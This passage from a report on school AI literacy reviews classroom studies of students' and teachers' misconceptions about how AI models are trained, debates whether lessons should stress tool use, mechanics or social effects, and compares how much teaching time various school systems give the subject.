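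| Product | Marked as using AI before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 38.5% | 65.6% |
| Spotify | 60.5% | 76.7% |
| Unlocking a phone by face | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| ChatGPT | 94.1% | 93.3% |
| Calculator | 28.8% | 30.1% |
| Microwave | 10.2% | 11.0% |

Students learned from the workshop that recommendation systems use AI. They weren't simply marking more products afterward, because the figures for calculators and microwaves hardly changed. But a student can know that Netflix uses AI and still think that programmers wrote the rules behind its recommendations.

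The calculator is the most informative item because an ordinary calculator follows rules that people wrote, so a student who understood the difference between writing rules and training a model would have a good reason to leave it unmarked. About three in ten students marked it both before and after a workshop that included a lesson on how AI learns from data. They may simply have thought that calculators are clever, or had in mind newer calculator apps that do use AI. Even so, the result suggests that these students did not reliably use the distinction to recognize AI.

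The study had no comparison group and no follow-up survey. Two of its five researchers are affiliated with the charity that runs the workshops. Adding a few questions from an existing concept inventory would have been easy and would have made the results far more informative. Bergh and colleagues themselves recommend that future studies measure more than students' perceptions.

### A lesson can follow a framework and leave out training

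*Democratizing Foundations of Problem-Solving with AI* (Pitts, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) used a test to evaluate an AI4K12-aligned unit in health science classes at a rural American middle school. Over seven days and about five hours, students learned breadth-first search, which finds the shortest route through a network by checking all the places one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The students applied it to road maps and then to tracing how a virus spreads from person to person.

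For the 41 students with complete results, the average score on five questions rose from 68% to 79%, a normalized gain of 0.34. That is higher than the 0.19 in Marx and colleagues' workshop, but the tests have almost nothing in common, and this one was short and closely tied to what students had just practiced. This study also had no comparison group.

Breadth-first search is a traditional part of AI, and the unit fits the second of the Five Big Ideas well. But people wrote the procedure, and it learns nothing from data. A student whose only AI lesson was this one would understand how a route finder works, but if she applied that understanding to ChatGPT, she would wrongly conclude that its behavior is programmed. A school therefore can't tell from the label "Aligned with AI4K12" whether a unit covers training. A teacher could prevent the misconception in a few minutes by adding that a chatbot's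 behavior comes mostly from training.

### What AI literacy is for

Official definitions of AI literacy are usually broad. The OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* defines it in the abstract as understanding how AI systems work, evaluating their outputs critically, and using them ethically and creatively. Schools with only a few hours for the subject have to decide which of these comes first, and people disagree about that.

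**Using tools well.** The World Economic Forum (2025) lists prompt engineering, or wording requests to an AI system, among the skills that students will need. The best argument for putting use first is that students already use these tools. The AILit framework cites a 2025 survey by Google and the agency Livity in which 88% of Europeans aged 13 to 15 used AI tools for learning and creative tasks at least a few times a week. In the Australian study, two-thirds used them for schoolwork. Students who ask chatbots for help benefit right away from learning to check the answers, and they can do that without knowing what a parameter is.

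Much of the guidance that American states have given their schools deals mainly with when students may use AI, how to protect their data and what counts as cheating. Ohio, for example, required every public school district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but a district can do so without teaching students anything about how AI is trained. California went further with a 2024 law that defines AI literacy to include how AI works and requires the state to consider adding AI literacy when it revises its frameworks for mathematics, science and history. Gecker and Bynum reported in August 2026 that in schools that teach AI literacy, the lessons often involve helping children see chatbots' flaws.

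Curricula that focus first on using AI give advice that goes out of date. Tricks for wording a prompt matter less as models get better at interpreting requests, and a list of a chatbot's current flaws may be outdated within a school year.

In *Teaching Middle and High School Students How AI Works* (2026), the middle school teacher Ross Hartley argues that students who understand how AI works are better prepared to use it effectively and responsibly. The best argument for this is that such an understanding also applies to future products. For example, a student who knows that a model without search generates references the same way it generates the rest of its answer has a reason to check the references from next year's model too.

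In one of Hartley's projects, students build a small robot car and train its sensor to recognize red, yellow and green. They then write rules that make the car stop at red, go at half speed at yellow and go at full speed at green. The car therefore has both a trained part and a programmed part. If it drives through a red light, students have to find out whether the sensor misidentified the color or their rule was wrong, which gives them practice in telling the two kinds of error apart.

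The argument against starting with how AI systems work is that it may take a lot of time and change little. In a study by Clerc and colleagues, students' scores on a questionnaire that partly covered ChatGPT's limits didn't reliably predict how well they handled a chatbot.

**Judging social effects.** AI affects people who never use a chatbot. It can help decide who gets a loan, and face recognition can work less well for some groups than for others. Students will also vote on how governments should regulate AI. The Australian survey gives a more immediate reason to put social effects first. Before the workshop, 82% of the students surveyed had seen deepfakes, which are AI-generated fake pictures, video or audio of real people. About 18% had shared one and 7% had made one, but only 34% felt confident that they would know what to do if someone made one of them. Knowing whom to tell would help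 a student in that position more than any knowledge about parameters.

People who put social effects first still need to teach some of the mechanics. A student who thinks that programmers wrote a biased model's behavior will blame a prejudiced programmer and expect a quick fix. She will then judge companies and laws by the wrong standard, for example by supporting a rule that makes companies delete the line of code responsible.

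Each side is right about something the others can't replace. A short lesson on training would probably support the other two aims, because both using AI and judging it involve predicting what it will do. This is a guess, since none of these studies measured such benefits. The AILit framework says that using AI tools doesn't in itself build the knowledge it describes. That seems right, since the engineering students who thought language models search a database had presumably used them a great deal.

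### What teachers know

Teachers can hold the same misconceptions as their students. In *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers*, Aji, Amriani and colleagues (2026) asked 132 teachers to explain what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and giving an answer. The survey ran from September to November 2025, as Indonesia began adding coding and AI to its national curriculum. The researchers excluded two teachers whose answers appeared to be AI-generated and sorted the rest into four groups.

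| How teachers explained ChatGPT | Share |
|---|---|
| It processes the instruction and gives a response | 69.2% |
| It finds the answer on the internet or in a database | 21.5% |
| Technical terms, such as tokenization | 4.6% |
| It adapts to the user over time | 4.6% |

The largest group mostly restated the question, which shows a gap in knowledge, or perhaps just a wish to finish the survey, rather than a misconception. The second group's answers are more worrying, although some of these teachers may have been describing what they had seen, since ChatGPT does sometimes search the web. But one wrote that it looks for information in its own data center, which is the storage belief. Even the technical answers often lacked detail, such as that ChatGPT "uses NLP [natural language processing] techniques."

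The true share of teachers with the lookup or storage belief could be higher than 21.5%, because some who gave vague answers may hold one of these beliefs too. The researchers recruited teachers through their own professional networks, which probably reached people who were more interested in technology than most. The sample isn't representative of teachers in Indonesia or in other countries.

These beliefs matter because teachers set classroom rules. Aji and colleagues point out that a teacher who sees ChatGPT as a search engine will make policies to match. She might let students cite it as a source, or accept a reference because the chatbot supplied it. Although the teachers' explanations were poor, 96% approved of teachers using AI and 85% approved of students using it. One teacher pasted in an answer containing the words "As an AI language model developed by Google," apparently without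 reading it.

Aji and colleagues don't think teachers need to become specialists. They recommend longer training that addresses misconceptions directly and has teachers demonstrate what they can do, for example by documenting how they checked an AI-supported lesson plan. In 2025 the Indonesian government reported training 62,898 teachers in coding and AI, fewer than 2% of the country's 3.9 million. The AILit framework reports that nearly 40% of teachers across OECD school systems had some training on AI in 2024, and it warns against training that covers only how to use the tools.

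### How much time schools have

*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) reports that teachers and others consulted on the AILit framework asked for a flexible classroom resource instead of an additional subject. Their request is understandable, because teachers already have exams to prepare for and other priorities. The framework therefore spreads AI across existing subjects. A history teacher, for example, might have students check an AI-generated account of an event against original sources.

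Teaching about AI across existing subjects saves timetable space but makes teachers' misconceptions matter more. A computer science teacher has probably come across the idea of training a model, but a history teacher may never have had a reason to. If nobody in the school is responsible for explaining it, students may check AI outputs in five subjects without learning in any of them how a model comes to produce those outputs.

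Some governments instead require a minimum number of teaching hours. South Korea's current national curriculum gives middle school students at least 68 hours of computing over three years, with AI as one of five areas. Beijing has required at least eight hours of AI lessons a year in its primary and secondary schools since autumn 2025. Beijing's minimum would come to 24 hours over three years, or about an hour and a quarter for each of the 19 AILit competences. Pitts and colleagues needed about five hours to teach a single search method. A three-hour workshop by Marx and colleagues did not change most of participants' beliefs about how a model works.

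Before the workshop in the Australian study, only 42% of students said they had learned about AI at school, and another 30% weren't sure. When they wanted to find out about AI, 74% turned to social media and 36% to teachers. Many students will therefore come to their first lesson on training with an explanation they picked up elsewhere.
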